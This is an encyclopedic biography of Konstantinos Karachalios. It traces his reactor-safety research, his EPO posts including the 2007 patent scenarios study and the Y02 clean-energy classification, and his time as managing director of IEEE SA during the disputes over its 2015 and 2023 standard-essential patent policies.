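# Konstantinos Karachalios: career at the European Patent Office and the IEEE Standards Association

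## Education, nuclear safety research and first posts at the European Patent Office

Konstantinos Karachalios is a Greek engineer who worked on nuclear reactor safety before joining the European Patent Office (EPO) in 1987. The EPO, an intergovernmental body in Munich, examines and grants European patents. He worked there until 2012, then became managing director of the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), a post he held until the end of 2023. The IEEE SA is the part of the engineering society IEEE that develops technical standards, including those behind Ethernet and Wi-Fi. Its managing director heads the paid staff, while its president and boards are volunteers.

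In outline, his career runs as follows:

- Dates unknown: master's degree and doctorate at the University of Stuttgart
- Before 1987: French-German research on large reactor accidents
- From 1987: the EPO, first as a patent examiner and in sales administration (neither post has exact dates)
- 1999–2000: head of the EPO's International Academy
- From 2000: co-operation with developing countries, later also relations with international organisations and work on *Scenarios for the Future*, the EPO's study of how patenting might change by 2025
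- August 2012 to the end of 2023: managing director of IEEE SA
- About 2024: strategic adviser to IEEE's executive director, and chair of the Resilient Futures Consortium, an alliance that promotes standards and policies on global problems

Most public information about Karachalios's life before 2012 comes from three short biographies. The earliest accompanies his Beijing talk *Whose game?* (2007). The second is IEEE's announcement of his appointment, *New Managing Director of the IEEE-SA* (Mills, 2012), which the association's president circulated to colleagues. The third, from about 2024, accompanies another of his talks, *Leadership Strategies for Innovation and Technology*. Other pages add little. *People on the Move*, a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), repeats the IEEE announcement. Carnegie Council's *Konstantinos Karachalios* and ITU's *Connecting the world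 and beyond* match the 2024 biography's account of his early career nearly word for word. Speakers or their employers typically supply such texts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Patents, standards and why they collide

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for up to twenty years. In return, the owner has to publish how the invention works. Examiners at a patent office compare each application with what was already public and refuse it if the invention is not new or would have been obvious to a skilled person. In Europe, national patent laws exist alongside a treaty, the European Patent Convention. Hoffmann Eitle's *The European Patent Convention for Foreign Practitioners* explains that a single procedure under this treaty can lead to protection in nearly forty countries. The EPO runs that procedure.

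A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a common requirement. Standards are developed by bodies such as IEEE SA, the European telecommunications standards institute ETSI, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. These bodies work largely through committees, where engineers from competing companies agree on one approach that all of them can implement.

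A patent is valuable because its owner can keep others out, which conflicts with a standard, whose value comes from everybody using it. In an invented example, ten companies want their wireless doorbells to ring on one another's speakers. Their engineers compare two methods of pairing a bell with a speaker and choose the one patented by a firm called Alder. The other method would have cost 10 cents more per bell. Before the choice, Alder could not have charged much more than 10 cents, since the other firms would have switched to that method. A few years later, millions of speakers in homes respond only to Alder's method. A doorbell that avoids the patent can't ring any of them, so Alder can ask for two euros per bell.

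Alder's patent has become a standard-essential patent, which means that anyone who implements the standard must use it. A real product may need many such patents. If fifty owners each wanted 1 per cent of the selling price, half the price would go on royalties.

Standards bodies commonly address this problem by asking owners of such patents to promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise commits Alder to offering licences but does not fix a price. Alder can argue that a fair price reflects everything its method adds to a doorbell, while the other firms can answer that it should reflect only what the method was worth before the standard made it compulsory. Alder does not hold all the bargaining power, because a doorbell maker can start selling first and then drag out the negotiations, leaving Alder to sue. In Beijing, Karachalios said that the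 patent and standards worlds had to "close the gap on the perceptions about what 'F' stands for".

Patent offices also have a more routine use for standards documents, which can show that an invention is not new. If an engineer had publicly described Alder's pairing method at a standards meeting before Alder filed its application, the method was not new and the office should have refused the patent. An examiner can only know this with access to the meeting's papers. According to Karachalios, the need for such documents led the EPO to join several standards bodies, including ETSI, ITU and the groups behind the JPEG and MPEG formats.

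### Stuttgart and the simulation of reactor accidents

According to the announcement that Mills circulated, Karachalios has two degrees from the University of Stuttgart: a master's in mechanical engineering and a doctorate in energy engineering, in the field of nuclear reactor safety. The biographies do not include his thesis title or the year of either degree.

The biographies are almost as brief about his first job. The 2007 biography describes him as "project leader and co-ordinator" for Franco-German co-operation on predicting and simulating large-scale accidents in nuclear plants. It omits which institutes took part, who paid, and when the project began and ended. The 2024 biography describes a "crucial role" in "successful" co-operation, which may be fair, but it gives no results that a reader could check.

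A reactor goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive products of fission keep decaying. If the cooling fails, for instance through a large leak, and the emergency cooling fails as well, that heat can melt the core (European Nuclear Society, *core meltdown*). Researchers cannot test this in a full-size power station, so they simulate it. They divide the accident into stages and write equations for how the fuel heats up, how the core loses its shape and what happens to the melt. They test the parts against laboratory experiments and join them into a larger program. *KESS* (Schatz and Hocke, 1995) describes one such program from Stuttgart's own institute for nuclear technology, a modular one with separate detailed models for the physical and chemical processes in a failing core.

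One possible stage is a thermal detonation, an explosion without any chemical reaction. When melt pours into water, it breaks into drops, and a film of steam forms around each drop and insulates it. A disturbance can collapse the film, so that water touches the hot melt and flashes into steam, which sends a pressure wave through the mixture. The wave accelerates the water more than the denser melt, so water rushes past the drops and shreds them. For a given volume of melt, the total surface area is inversely proportional to the diameter of the drops, so breaking 1-centimetre drops into 0.1-millimetre fragments increases it a hundredfold. Heat then passes into the water far faster, which strengthens the wave before it reaches the next drops.

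Safety depends on how much of the melt's heat turns into mechanical work, since that work could damage the plant. Thermopedia, a technical encyclopaedia, has estimates of the upper limit for this share. It was highest when melt and water took up nearly equal volumes.

The Stuttgart institute had its own models of the process. *A transient two-phase model to describe thermal detonations based on hydrodynamic fragmentation* (1983) presented one that followed the explosion as it built up and allowed for the different speeds of melt and water. In an example case, the model's results were consistent with those of the institute's steady-state model, which covers a wave that has settled into a constant form. The transient model's results also agreed very well with an experiment on molten tin and water. The institute ran calculations for corium too, the molten mixture of fuel and metal from a damaged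 core. The agreement with the tin experiment is weaker evidence for those calculations, because corium is far hotter.

Karachalios may have done some of this modelling himself, as well as co-ordinating other people's research. In *Modelling of multiphase detonations with drop disintegration*, Carachalios, Unger and Bürger (1988) presented steady-state and transient codes for the same kind of explosion and applied them to large-scale contact between melt and coolant. The first author's given name was Constantinos, and "Constantinos Carachalios" is another way of writing the same Greek name in Latin letters. The subject fits Karachalios's doctorate, and the approach closely resembles the Stuttgart institute's. The paper appeared a year after he joined the EPO, which is consistent with the slow pace of journal publication. The identification is still an inference from a name and a subject.

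### From patent examiner to technical co-operation

Karachalios joined the EPO in 1987. The 2007 biography lists two jobs before 1999, one as an examiner and one in Vienna, but gives no dates for either.

Patent examiners are engineers and scientists who search earlier patents and technical literature for anything close to the invention in an application, put their objections to the applicant, and decide with colleagues whether to grant the patent. Justin Woods, for example, examined computer-related inventions at the EPO for 16 years, according to a profile by the law firm FRKelly. He handled European, international and national applications, and chaired many of the hearings at which applicants argued their case. Karachalios's biographies do not include the technical field in which he examined.

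In Vienna he worked on restructuring the sales administration of the EPO's sub-office there. Patent offices supply data and search tools to people who use patents as a source of technical information. Later, from 2011 to 2020, Heiko Wongel ran a directorate in Vienna that promoted and marketed the EPO's patent information tools, according to Sagacious IP's *Heiko Wongel*. If the Vienna office did similar work in Karachalios's time, he was probably reorganising the sale of patent information, but this is a guess based on the later period.

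He headed the International Academy in 1999 and 2000. Its name suggests that it trained people from outside the EPO, but the biographies do not describe its courses, staff or budget.

After that he moved to co-operation programmes for developing countries. The IEEE announcement that Mills passed on gives his post as manager of international technical co-operation for Africa and the Middle East. The biographies list no projects or partner countries. The EPO's dealings with China are an example of co-operation between patent offices, although China was not his region and he first went there for the 2007 talk. He told that audience that the EPO began working with the Chinese patent office in 1985, the year the Chinese office was founded. Tian Lipu, the Chinese office's commissioner in 2007, had once trained at the EPO. The two offices signed a strategic partnership agreement in June 2007.

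The three biographies do not agree on what he did in these posts, and the differences all run in one direction:

| Area | Karachalios, 2007 | Mills, 2012 | Karachalios, about 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | Head of the International Academy, 1999–2000 | Head of the International Academy | Established the EPO's "patent academy" |
| Developing countries | Worked on co-operation programmes | Managed technical co-operation for Africa and the Middle East | Established the department for technical assistance |
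| Policy | In charge of relations with international and intergovernmental organisations | Worked in external relations, with a focus on public policy | Established the public policy department |

The latest biography describes Karachalios as the founder of the departments, while the two earlier ones list only posts he held. Both versions could be true, since the first head of a new unit is often the person who sets it up. The academy is the hardest case because its name changes as well. The "patent academy" in the latest biography sounds like the EPO's current European Patent Academy, but it is unclear whether that is the International Academy under a new name, its successor or a separate body. If they are the same, Karachalios may have been both founder and first head. If they are separate, the later claim needs separate evidence, because the only academy post in the earlier biographies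 is at the International Academy.

The earlier wording is safer to rely on because it is closer to the events, and the 2007 text dates from when he still worked at the EPO, among colleagues who would have known who had founded what. IEEE's 2012 announcement also credits him with running the academy, not with creating it, although IEEE had good reason to present its new managing director well.

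## Policy work at the European Patent Office: patent scenarios and talks with standards bodies

In March 2004 Alain Pompidou, soon to become president of the EPO, decided to sponsor a study of what the patent system might look like in twenty years. The study became the EPO's *Scenarios for the Future* (2007), a book of more than 120 pages describing four versions of 2025. Karachalios belonged to the core task force and was one of the book's five editors, with Guy Carmichael, Marcus Müller, Berthold Rutz and the project leader, Shirin Elahi.

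A scenario is a plausible story about the future that people use to test present plans, not to predict what will happen. For example, a company that expects to rely on royalties can ask whether its plan would still work if voters turned against patents. If the plan fails in three scenarios out of four, the company has learned something even if none of them comes true.

### How the team made the scenarios

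The EPO began the work with interviews. By April 2005 it had conducted more than 60, all open-ended, and over the next year it added about 40 that went into more detail. The interviewees came from business, politics, universities, campaign groups, the media and other patent offices, and they included critics of the system. The book gives the total as "over 100", but Pompidou spoke of about 150 at the launch, and Karachalios gave the same figure later that year. The higher number may include less formal conversations.

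The team then looked for driving forces, meaning large pressures a patent office cannot control, such as new technology or a shift in world power. About 40 EPO employees took part as "scenario builders". By May 2006 they had formed four groups, on society, technology, the economy and geopolitics, according to Gerhardsen (2006), in *EPO Completes First Part Of Its 2020 Scenario Project*. Karachalios headed the geopolitics group. Each group was to test its ideas in a workshop with almost as many outsiders as staff.

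Before publication, the planned horizon moved from 2020 to 2025. The book has five driving forces: power, global competition, the rate of change, the risk of failure in interdependent systems, and a "knowledge paradox", in which more information does not bring more useful knowledge. Each of the four original themes still became the dominant force in one of the finished scenarios. The builders also considered a business-as-usual future, but decided that it did not stand up to scrutiny.

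Karachalios's contribution is hard to separate from other people's. He coordinated the geopolitical work, and his 2007 Beijing talk has the same title as the geopolitical scenario. But Elahi led the project, dozens of colleagues contributed, and a copywriter, Richard Young, worked on the text.

### Four versions of 2025

| Scenario | Who holds power | What happens to patents |
|---|---|---|
| Market Rules | Multinational companies with large patent portfolios | Patents spread to new subjects, including more kinds of services. Countries recognise one another's patents to cope with the volume. |
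| Whose Game? | Rising nations, above all in Asia | Governments use patents as weapons in economic rivalry. Enforcement gets harder, and many developing countries stay outside the system. |
| Trees of Knowledge | Popular movements that unite campaigners, businesses and some governments | Public distrust gradually wears the system away. Knowledge becomes a common good, though inventors still earn some reward. |
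| Blue Skies | Technocrats and politicians who are responding to global crises | The system splits. Older technologies keep ordinary patents, while fast-moving ones get weaker rights, such as the licence of right. |

Under a licence of right, anyone may use an invention in return for payment, and the owner cannot refuse.

The book also considers how widely people would accept each system as legitimate. In Market Rules, business accepts the system and nobody else's view counts. In Whose Game? no system has worldwide legitimacy, and in Trees of Knowledge the classic patent monopoly has lost it. The patent system wins back general acceptance only in Blue Skies, by giving up the principle that every invention gets the same kind of patent. It was bold for a patent office to publish this, even with a disclaimer that the scenarios did not represent its views.

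### Tension in the patent system

Karachalios explained why the EPO wanted such a study in *A Look At The EPO Project On The Future Of Intellectual Property* (2006), an interview with the specialist news service Intellectual Property Watch. He said there was a "widespread perception that the system is coming under stress". His best evidence was the EPO's own growth. Its founders had expected it to have about 2,500 staff and handle at most 40,000 applications a year, but less than thirty years later it had 6,500 staff and received 200,000 applications.

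He said the growth came from a European market for patents that the EPO had created and its planners had not fully allowed for, and from applicants seeking patents in new fields such as biotechnology, nanotechnology and business methods. He saw the growth as a result of the system's success but doubted it could continue. He thought governments were unlikely to change the patent treaties before 2020, so the argument would be about how to interpret and use them.

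In a part of the interview that has aged less well, Karachalios suggested, with caveats, that two generations might have to absorb as much technological progress as 25,000 years would bring at the pace of the year 2000. He reached that figure by extrapolating a trend, though a few answers later he used the EPO's growth to show that extrapolating from solid experience can go wrong.

The EPO launched the book in Munich on 18 and 19 April 2007 and offered 20,000 free copies. In *European Patent Office Issues Report On Future, Celebrates Present*, Gerhardsen (2007) quoted Karachalios as saying there was "a lot of tension" in the system. The EPO had concluded that a debate about patents would happen anyway and that the office would have no part in it unless it acted first. Karachalios thought the office was fairly free to do this because it was neither a political organisation nor part of the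 European Union, though he acknowledged that the project was political.

Rafael Ramirez, a scenario specialist at Oxford University, called the scenario work "quite a courageous project", but he had worked on it. Jean-Pierre Contzen, an adviser to Portugal's science minister, found the book comprehensive but too passive, with an "element of fatality". His criticism has some merit. In 2006 Karachalios had praised a United Nations study of AIDS in Africa because its three outcomes depended on how much responsibility political leaders took. The EPO instead built each of its stories around a dominant outside force, so people's decisions have less effect on the outcome.

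Others at the launch argued about who would shape the future of patents. Gerhardsen (2007), in *EPO Report Prompts Debate On New Models For IP System*, quoted Sisule Musungu, a researcher in Geneva, who saw a "seen it all, know it all" mood in an audience mainly of lawyers and industry. He thought it unrealistic to expect the 50,000 or so people in the patent profession to keep control. Ingrid Schneider of the University of Hamburg wanted legislators to set new limits on what people can patent. James Love, of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, expected patents to lose their exclusivity and owners to manage them collectively. He compared this to internet users' move from paying by the minute to paying a flat fee. Representatives of IBM and Philips were less willing to see a conflict, saying that industry was moving towards open source but that open source itself relied on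 intellectual property rights.

Musungu also warned that the EPO could gain least from its own project if it did not continue the work. Alison Brimelow, who was about to succeed Pompidou, promised to stay engaged in the debate.

### Talks with standards bodies

While the scenario team was at work, the EPO also began holding regular talks with standards bodies, a more modest effort. In September 2006 it invited several that it already had links with to an informal workshop. Karachalios told his Beijing audience that the debate was lively and, at least at first, "somewhat confrontational". The EPO kept it practical by asking what the two sides could improve "without questioning the fundamentals". It wanted its examiners to have better access to technical papers, and it wanted policies that patent offices and standards bodies could each put into effect.

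By his account, the workshop led to better mutual understanding and some practical suggestions. He did not list the suggestions or name the bodies that attended, so his account is weak evidence that the workshop changed anything. The EPO continued to engage with standards bodies, and in July 2007 it attended the twelfth Global Standards Collaboration meeting in Kobe, Japan, where standards bodies from different regions compare their work. It was the only patent office there and attended as an "active observer".

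Karachalios combined the two projects in a talk in Beijing in October 2007, at a symposium organised by the EU and China. He asked what would happen to patents in technical standards in each of the four scenarios. Alder, the fictional firm whose patent every doorbell maker needs, can serve as a test case.

In Market Rules, large companies, some of them Asian, fight over whose technology goes into each standard. They want the same standards worldwide because that suits their business. Alder could do very well here, but so could a patent troll, a firm that makes no products and collects patents to demand payment. If a troll bought Alder's patent, it wouldn't need anyone else's patents because it wouldn't sell doorbells, so the other companies would have little to bargain with.

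In *Whose Game?*, governments come to dominate the competition. Rising powers use standards and patents to gain an economic advantage, and the West responds with a transatlantic free-trade zone. Products from outside must meet the zone's environmental and labour rules, so doorbells can be sold there only if the factory that makes them complies. Asian countries form another bloc with partners in Latin America. Alder's patent might then matter less than which bloc had adopted its method.

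In Trees of Knowledge, the public demands standards that are free of intellectual property, and patent offices grant very few patents in the field, so Alder would probably have no patent to enforce.

Under Blue Skies, licences of right apply to almost all standards in telecommunications, audio-video media and computing, so Alder has to let every doorbell maker use its method. The engineers who wanted this reform are soon disappointed, because companies start to argue about which technologies it covers. "It is the lawyers' triumph again," Karachalios said. Companies would also argue about the price, which a licence of right, like a FRAND promise, leaves open.

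Karachalios told his audience that these consequences were only plausible examples, which a small group of experts had brainstormed for the symposium. He ended by offering to lend trained EPO staff to any group that wanted to explore what fairness might mean in the four worlds, or to hold a second workshop that included Asian standards bodies.

### The scenarios after 2025

By 2025, parts of the four scenarios had come about, but none had as a whole. The shift towards Asia in Whose Game? had happened, and China's patent office now receives more applications than any other. Europe's patent system kept growing and consolidating, broadly as in Market Rules. The EPO grew from 32 member states in 2007 to 40 when Moldova joined on 1 June 2026. Applicants can now obtain a unitary patent, a single right that covers the participating EU countries.

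Other parts of the scenarios did not happen. Europe and North America have not formed a single market, and public distrust has not worn away the patent system as it does in Trees of Knowledge. In its retrospective *Patents under pressure?*, the patent services firm Dennemeyer rated that scenario the most extreme of the four. The EPO still receives nearly 200,000 applications a year, according to its *About the Observatory*. That is close to the 2006 figure, although the two totals may not count the same things. If they are comparable, applications to the EPO have not kept rising as they do in Market Rules.

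In Blue Skies, a general licence of right is the normal rule for whole industries. This has not happened. The closest recent development is an EU regulation, in force since January 2026, that allows compulsory licences in a crisis. Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations* explains that other options, especially voluntary agreements, must have failed or be too slow, that the patent owner gets a hearing and a reasonable fee, and that the licence ends with the crisis.

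Karachalios said in Beijing that the scenarios "were not conceived as predictions", though he added that several elements already looked increasingly probable. It is fairer to judge them by whether they helped anyone make better decisions than by whether they came true. He reported interest from government agencies, the European Commission, campaign groups and think tanks, but described getting people to use the scenarios as a goal not yet reached.

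The EPO is repeating the exercise with *Scenarios for the future 2025-2045*. It announced the new study as "building on the foundations" of the old one, and wrote in its 2025 partnerships report that the study "mirrors" the earlier project. The work starts with a review of how the patent system changed between 2007 and 2025, and the EPO plans a public consultation in early 2027 and results that June. The 2007 team worked mainly at the global level and asked what legitimacy patents would have. The new scenarios instead concern Europe's innovation and technology, and the announcement includes no question about legitimacy.

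### A classification for clean-energy patents

In the Blue Skies scenario, climate change makes it urgent to spread new technology, and people develop new ways to search and classify knowledge. From 2009 the EPO itself built a system of this kind for clean energy, and Karachalios helped to publish it.

In the UN climate negotiations, many developing countries wanted to use exceptions to patent rights to get clean technology more easily. Many industrialised countries and business associations replied that companies would develop and share such technology only if patents protected it. Neither side had much data, so the EPO joined the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and a trade think tank, the International Centre for Trade and Sustainable Development (ICTSD), in a study, *Patents and clean energy* (2010).

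The researchers first had to find the patents. Patent offices sort documents by technical features, which often don't match the categories policymakers care about. For example, the international classification had only one code that explicitly covered carbon capture. That code included patents on removing carbon monoxide, which had little bearing on the question, but left out common ways of capturing carbon dioxide and all methods of storing it underground.

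EPO examiners solved this by adding a second layer of labels, called Y02, to the ordinary codes. For each of about 200 categories, they wrote a search combining existing codes with keywords, checked the results and tagged the documents. The EPO can rerun the searches to tag new patents. In April 2010, a search using the old carbon-capture code returned 2,606 patent families (a family is a group of applications for the same invention in different countries). A search using the new codes returned 3,174, and only 1,037 were in both sets. The new data also showed a sharp peak in 2002 that did not appear under the old code. Almost all of it came from Shell, which had applied for a very large number of patents on carbon storage that year.

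The scheme became public in June 2010 with about 17,000 patents (Patent Librarian, *New ECLA Codes for Green Technologies*, 2010). By February 2020 it had almost 2,000 codes and covered more than 3 million documents (Ménière, *EPO and climate change mitigation technologies*, 2020). A research review, *Economic complexity and the sustainability transition* (2023), called it "a major advancement" because people without specialist training could now find climate patents easily. Counts of green patents still need careful interpretation, since they can rise when examiners revise the codes, even if inventors have filed nothing new.

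Karachalios presented the scheme at a trade symposium in December 2009, when his title was scenarios analyst. In *New Classification Scheme For Clean Energy Patents To Facilitate Technology Transfer*, Saez (2009) quoted him calling it the "most interesting outcome of this project". He and the EPO's chief economist, Nikolaus Thumm, are the two people from the EPO listed among the editors and contributors of the 2010 report. The page that lists them credits the scheme to a team of examiners under Victor Veefkind and Javier Hurtado.

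He also co-wrote the journal article that introduced the scheme to patent specialists, *A new EPO classification scheme for climate change mitigation technologies* (2012). *Knowledge for a warmer world* (Hötte and Jee, 2021), a study that relies on the Y02 codes, lists him as the fourth of the article's five authors, after Veefkind, Hurtado and Stefano Angelucci. He therefore probably edited, explained and promoted the scheme, while the examiners designed it.

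## Running the IEEE Standards Association and the dispute over its patent policy

On 27 June 2012 James Prendergast, IEEE's executive director, told the organisation's board that Karachalios would become managing director of IEEE SA on 20 August. He succeeded Judith Gorman, who retired that year. Accounts that date the appointment to 2011 are a year too early.

IEEE SA had about 1,500 standards and projects under development in early 2015, and IEEE as a whole had more than 400,000 members, according to a US Justice Department letter about the association's patent policy (Hesse, 2015). ITU credits Karachalios with expanding the association's "global presence and activities", but its biography of him gives no figures for offices, members or countries, so the size of that expansion is hard to judge.

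The managing director reported to Prendergast and sat on IEEE's Management Council, but volunteers took the formal decisions. Under IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual*, a Board of Governors appoints a Standards Board of 18 to 26 voting members, which gives every standard final approval. The managing director, or another member of staff, serves as the Standards Board's secretary and has no vote. The patent policy is part of that board's bylaws. Changing them now requires approval by two-thirds of the Standards Board members present and then by the governors, according to IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*. Karachalios could therefore advise the boards and argue for a policy in public but could not adopt one, although ITU's biography lists reform of the patent policy among his achievements. The reform became the main dispute of his time in office.

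### How IEEE rewrote its policy

When implementing an IEEE standard may require using a patent, the association asks the patent's owner for a letter of assurance. The owner can promise to license the patent for free, to license it on reasonable terms, or not to enforce it. It can also refuse to promise anything, or send no letter. IEEE takes a missing letter into account but can still approve the standard.

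The problem was how to interpret the word "reasonable". Hesse cited two cases about Wi-Fi patents that American judges decided in 2013. In one, the owner of 19 patents proposed $16.17 for each tablet computer, and the judge set damages of less than 10 cents. In the other, Motorola first asked Microsoft for $6 to $8 per Xbox console, and the judge arrived at about 3.5 cents. Although no one paid these opening demands, a company planning a new product could hardly budget with such a wide range.

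IEEE had tried a milder remedy in 2007, when it invited patent owners to state their highest rates in advance. Only two of about 40 letters did so. In March 2013, seven months after Karachalios arrived, the chair of the association's Patent Committee appointed a temporary group to look at the policy again. The group published four drafts for comment and received 680 comments. The final draft then went through these steps:

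- June 2014: the Patent Committee approved it by 3 votes to 2.
- August 2014: the Standards Board approved it by 14 to 5.
- 6 December 2014: the Board of Governors approved it by 9 to 3.
- 2 February 2015: the Justice Department wrote that it did not intend to challenge the policy.
- 8 February 2015: IEEE's Board of Directors approved it, as the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *New Standards-Related Patent Policy by IEEE* (2015) reported.

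Critics told the department that companies wanting lower royalties had taken over the process, and most of their complaints concerned the temporary group. Hesse took the complaint seriously but could not conclude that the process raised antitrust concerns, because opponents could comment and speak at several levels. This finding on competition law does not settle whether a body that works by consensus should have gone ahead after a 3–2 vote in the committee that knew the subject best.

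The new text defined a reasonable rate as fair payment for the patented technology, without any extra value that came from its inclusion in the standard. In the doorbell example, Alder could charge for how well its pairing method works, but not for the fact that millions of speakers respond to nothing else. The policy recommended three further considerations, without requiring them:

- what the invention adds to the smallest product on sale that follows the standard and uses the patent, such as a chip
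- what it adds in light of all the other patents essential to the same standard
- comparable earlier licences, provided that the owner had not obtained them by threatening a court order

Patent owners who gave the promise also had to license makers of both components and finished products. They could not demand licences to unrelated patents in return.

The most disputed change concerned court orders that stop a company from making or selling a product. A patent owner who had promised a reasonable licence could not seek such an order unless the user refused to take part in a court case over the terms or to comply with its result. If either side appealed in time, the owner also had to wait for the first appeal to be decided.

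### A royalty on a phone or on its chip

A hypothetical company, Alder, owns a patent that every Wi-Fi device needs and asks for a royalty of 1 per cent. The royalty would be $5 if based on the price of a $500 phone, but 4 cents if based on the price of the $4 Wi-Fi chip inside it.

Supporters of the smaller base can point to a second, $1,000 phone with the same chip and a much better camera. Alder's royalty doubles to $10 on that phone, although Alder contributed nothing to the camera. Opponents can answer that a chip's price may be a poor measure of what Wi-Fi is worth to the phone's user. If Alder's invention makes the phone worth $3 more to buyers, a royalty of 4 cents gives Alder little more than 1 per cent of that value.

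In principle, the choice of base does not determine the royalty, because the percentage can be adjusted to match. For example, 0.008 per cent of the phone's price is also 4 cents. But the choice affects the bargaining, because a demand for 125 per cent of a chip's price sounds absurd, even though it is the same $5 as 1 per cent of the phone's price.

Hesse noted that the policy only recommended the smaller base and left room for other evidence. In a second letter to IEEE, her successor, Makan Delrahim (2020), argued that a recommended factor would still influence negotiations, especially when the list contained no alternative based on the whole product. He also pointed out that companies often base licences on revenue from finished products. Another option is a flat fee. In the *Report on the Sharing Sessions on Standard Essential Patents* (2025) from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property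 agency, a representative of the licensing platform Avanci gives its price for 4G in a car as $20, which it shares among 62 patent holders.

### The case for each side

Supporters worried most about hold-up, the kind of demand that Alder could make once millions of speakers depended on its method. Hesse called the threat of exclusion from a market "a powerful weapon". A phone maker that faces a ban over one patent may pay almost anything to keep selling, since the ban would cost it the revenue from the entire phone. Under the new policy, the patent owner lost this threat but could still sue for royalties.

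Patent owners worried about hold-out, in which a company like the doorbell maker sells first and negotiates later. If Alder can't get a ban, the company can lose in court years later and still pay only roughly what it would have owed at the start. Owners of large patent collections also feared that users would make them litigate one patent at a time. Hesse replied that lawsuits are expensive for both sides, that a court may set a higher rate than the owner had offered before the suit, and that judges can make a user deposit money while the case continues. These risks deter a company facing Ericsson or Qualcomm, but are less of a deterrent when the patent owner is a small inventor who can't afford to sue.

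Opponents also challenged the policy before ANSI, which accredits American standards bodies. Intellectual Property Watch's *IEEE Patent Policy Changes Seek To Put Brakes On Surging Litigation* (2016) reports the argument by Dina Kallay of Ericsson that courts would treat patents under the policy as less valuable than they would be under existing law. The economist J. Gregory Sidak argued in *Bias to Suppress Royalties for Standard Essential Patents* that the new limits must reduce what owners receive because they cut off the highest negotiated royalties. He is probably right that owners would receive less. But supporters regarded the highest royalties as the product of hold-up and wanted to cut them off, so his argument does not show that owners lost anything they deserved.

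### Licensing letters and technical work after 2015

The clearest change was in the letters of assurance. From January 2016 to June 2019, 77 per cent of the letters about Wi-Fi were negative, meaning the sender declined to promise a licence on the new terms. Delrahim took this figure from an article by David Cohen, whose title called the policy "A Natural Experiment in Devaluing Technology", but anyone can check it against IEEE's public list of letters. In 2019 ANSI declined to approve two Wi-Fi amendments as American national standards, which Delrahim attributed to the negative letters.

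A critic writing on the legal news site JD Supra reported that 75 per cent of those who sent letters in 2021 rejected the 2015 policy. That was 18 of only 24 letters, and in 15 of the 18 the sender still offered a licence on the terms from before 2015. The other three were refusals. The share of letters is also a poor guide to the share of patents, because one letter can cover a single patent or hundreds, and promises from before 2015 remained in force.

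ACT | The App Association's *IEEE Must Keep Its 2015 Patent Policy Updates* (2021) cites the research firm IPlytics, which counted technical contributions to IEEE standards before and after the change. Contributions fell in 2013 and 2014, recovered after the policy took effect and reached a record in 2017. In the IEEE 802 groups, which develop Wi-Fi, the record came in 2018. ACT is a trade group that Apple helps to fund, and a before-and-after count can't show what would have happened under the old policy. Work on Wi-Fi 6 in those years would probably have raised the count anyway.

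Timothy Simcoe of Boston University and Qing Zhang of the consultancy Charles River Associates compared IEEE's change of patent rules with a 2003 decision by the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, to move from licences on reasonable terms to free ones. They found little or no measurable decline in participation after either change, according to the *Comprehensive Empirical Study on Multiple SSO IPR Policy Revisions* from Unified Patents, an organisation that challenges patents and supported the research. The web consortium's change was more drastic, so the absence of a clear decline there makes the IEEE result easier to believe, although web companies may depend less on royalties than makers of wireless technology do.

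Kirti Gupta and Georgios Effraimidis reached the opposite conclusion. Gupta was an economist at Qualcomm, which earns a large part of its profit from patent licences. C-IP2, a university research centre that regards the hold-up theory as unproven, presents their work with approval in *Study Finds IEEE's 2015 Patent Policy Sowing Uncertainty and Slowing Innovation* (2018). In a law journal article, Singh (2023) also associates the policy with a rise in negative letters and stalled standards.

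The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because engineers could keep bringing proposals to meetings while their employers' lawyers declined to promise licences. In 2015 Hesse had treated this freedom as a safeguard, since owners who disliked the new promise could avoid it and still take part. But it also undermined the policy's purpose. A company building a Wi-Fi device got no new protection from an owner who refused to sign, and those owners were likely the ones who cared most about royalties.

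### Pressure from Washington and the 2023 revision

Delrahim wrote his letter in September 2020 mainly because people were calling the 2015 letter an endorsement of the policy, a practice he said "must stop". He suspected that IEEE's advocacy had contributed to the mistake. As an example, he cited a South Korean decision against Qualcomm, in which the competition authority claimed American support for IEEE's limits on court orders.

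He was right on the narrow point, since Hesse had written that it was not the department's role to decide whether the policy was right for IEEE. But she had also concluded that the policy's likely benefits outweighed any harm to competition, so readers had some reason to take her letter as favourable. Delrahim considered that analysis outdated. He thought courts had since accepted several ways to calculate royalties, and he saw little evidence that hold-up was a serious problem. He encouraged IEEE to consider changing the policy.

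The department reversed itself again in April 2021, after a change of administration. It restored the 2015 letter and reclassified Delrahim's as advocacy, according to MLex's *US DOJ restores 2015 business review letter on IEEE's patent policy* (2021). IEEE revised the policy anyway. Its Board of Governors approved the new text without objections on 30 September 2022, effective 1 January 2023, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Announces Decision on Its Standards-related Patent Policy* (2022).

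| Subject | Policy of 2015 | Policy from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Value that comes from being in the standard | Does not count towards a reasonable rate | No change |
| Basis for valuing the patent | Parties should consider the smallest product that uses it | Parties may consider that product or another appropriate level |
| Earlier licences | Should count if comparable and free of any threat of a court order | May count if comparable |
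| Court orders against users | Only if the user refuses to take part in a court case or to accept its result, including a first appeal | Not against a user who is willing to negotiate in good faith |
| Makers of components | Entitled to a licence | No change |

Suppose a phone maker answers every letter from a patent holder for three years but never accepts an offer. Under the 2015 policy, the patent holder had to take the phone maker to court and wait for the outcome before seeking a ban on the phones. Under the new policy, it can seek a ban sooner if it can persuade a judge that the phone maker was never willing to agree. The phone maker can reply that it only wanted more information or preferred to let a court decide, and neither counts as bad faith by itself. The new test is therefore less clear than the old one, because it depends on how a judge reads the correspondence.

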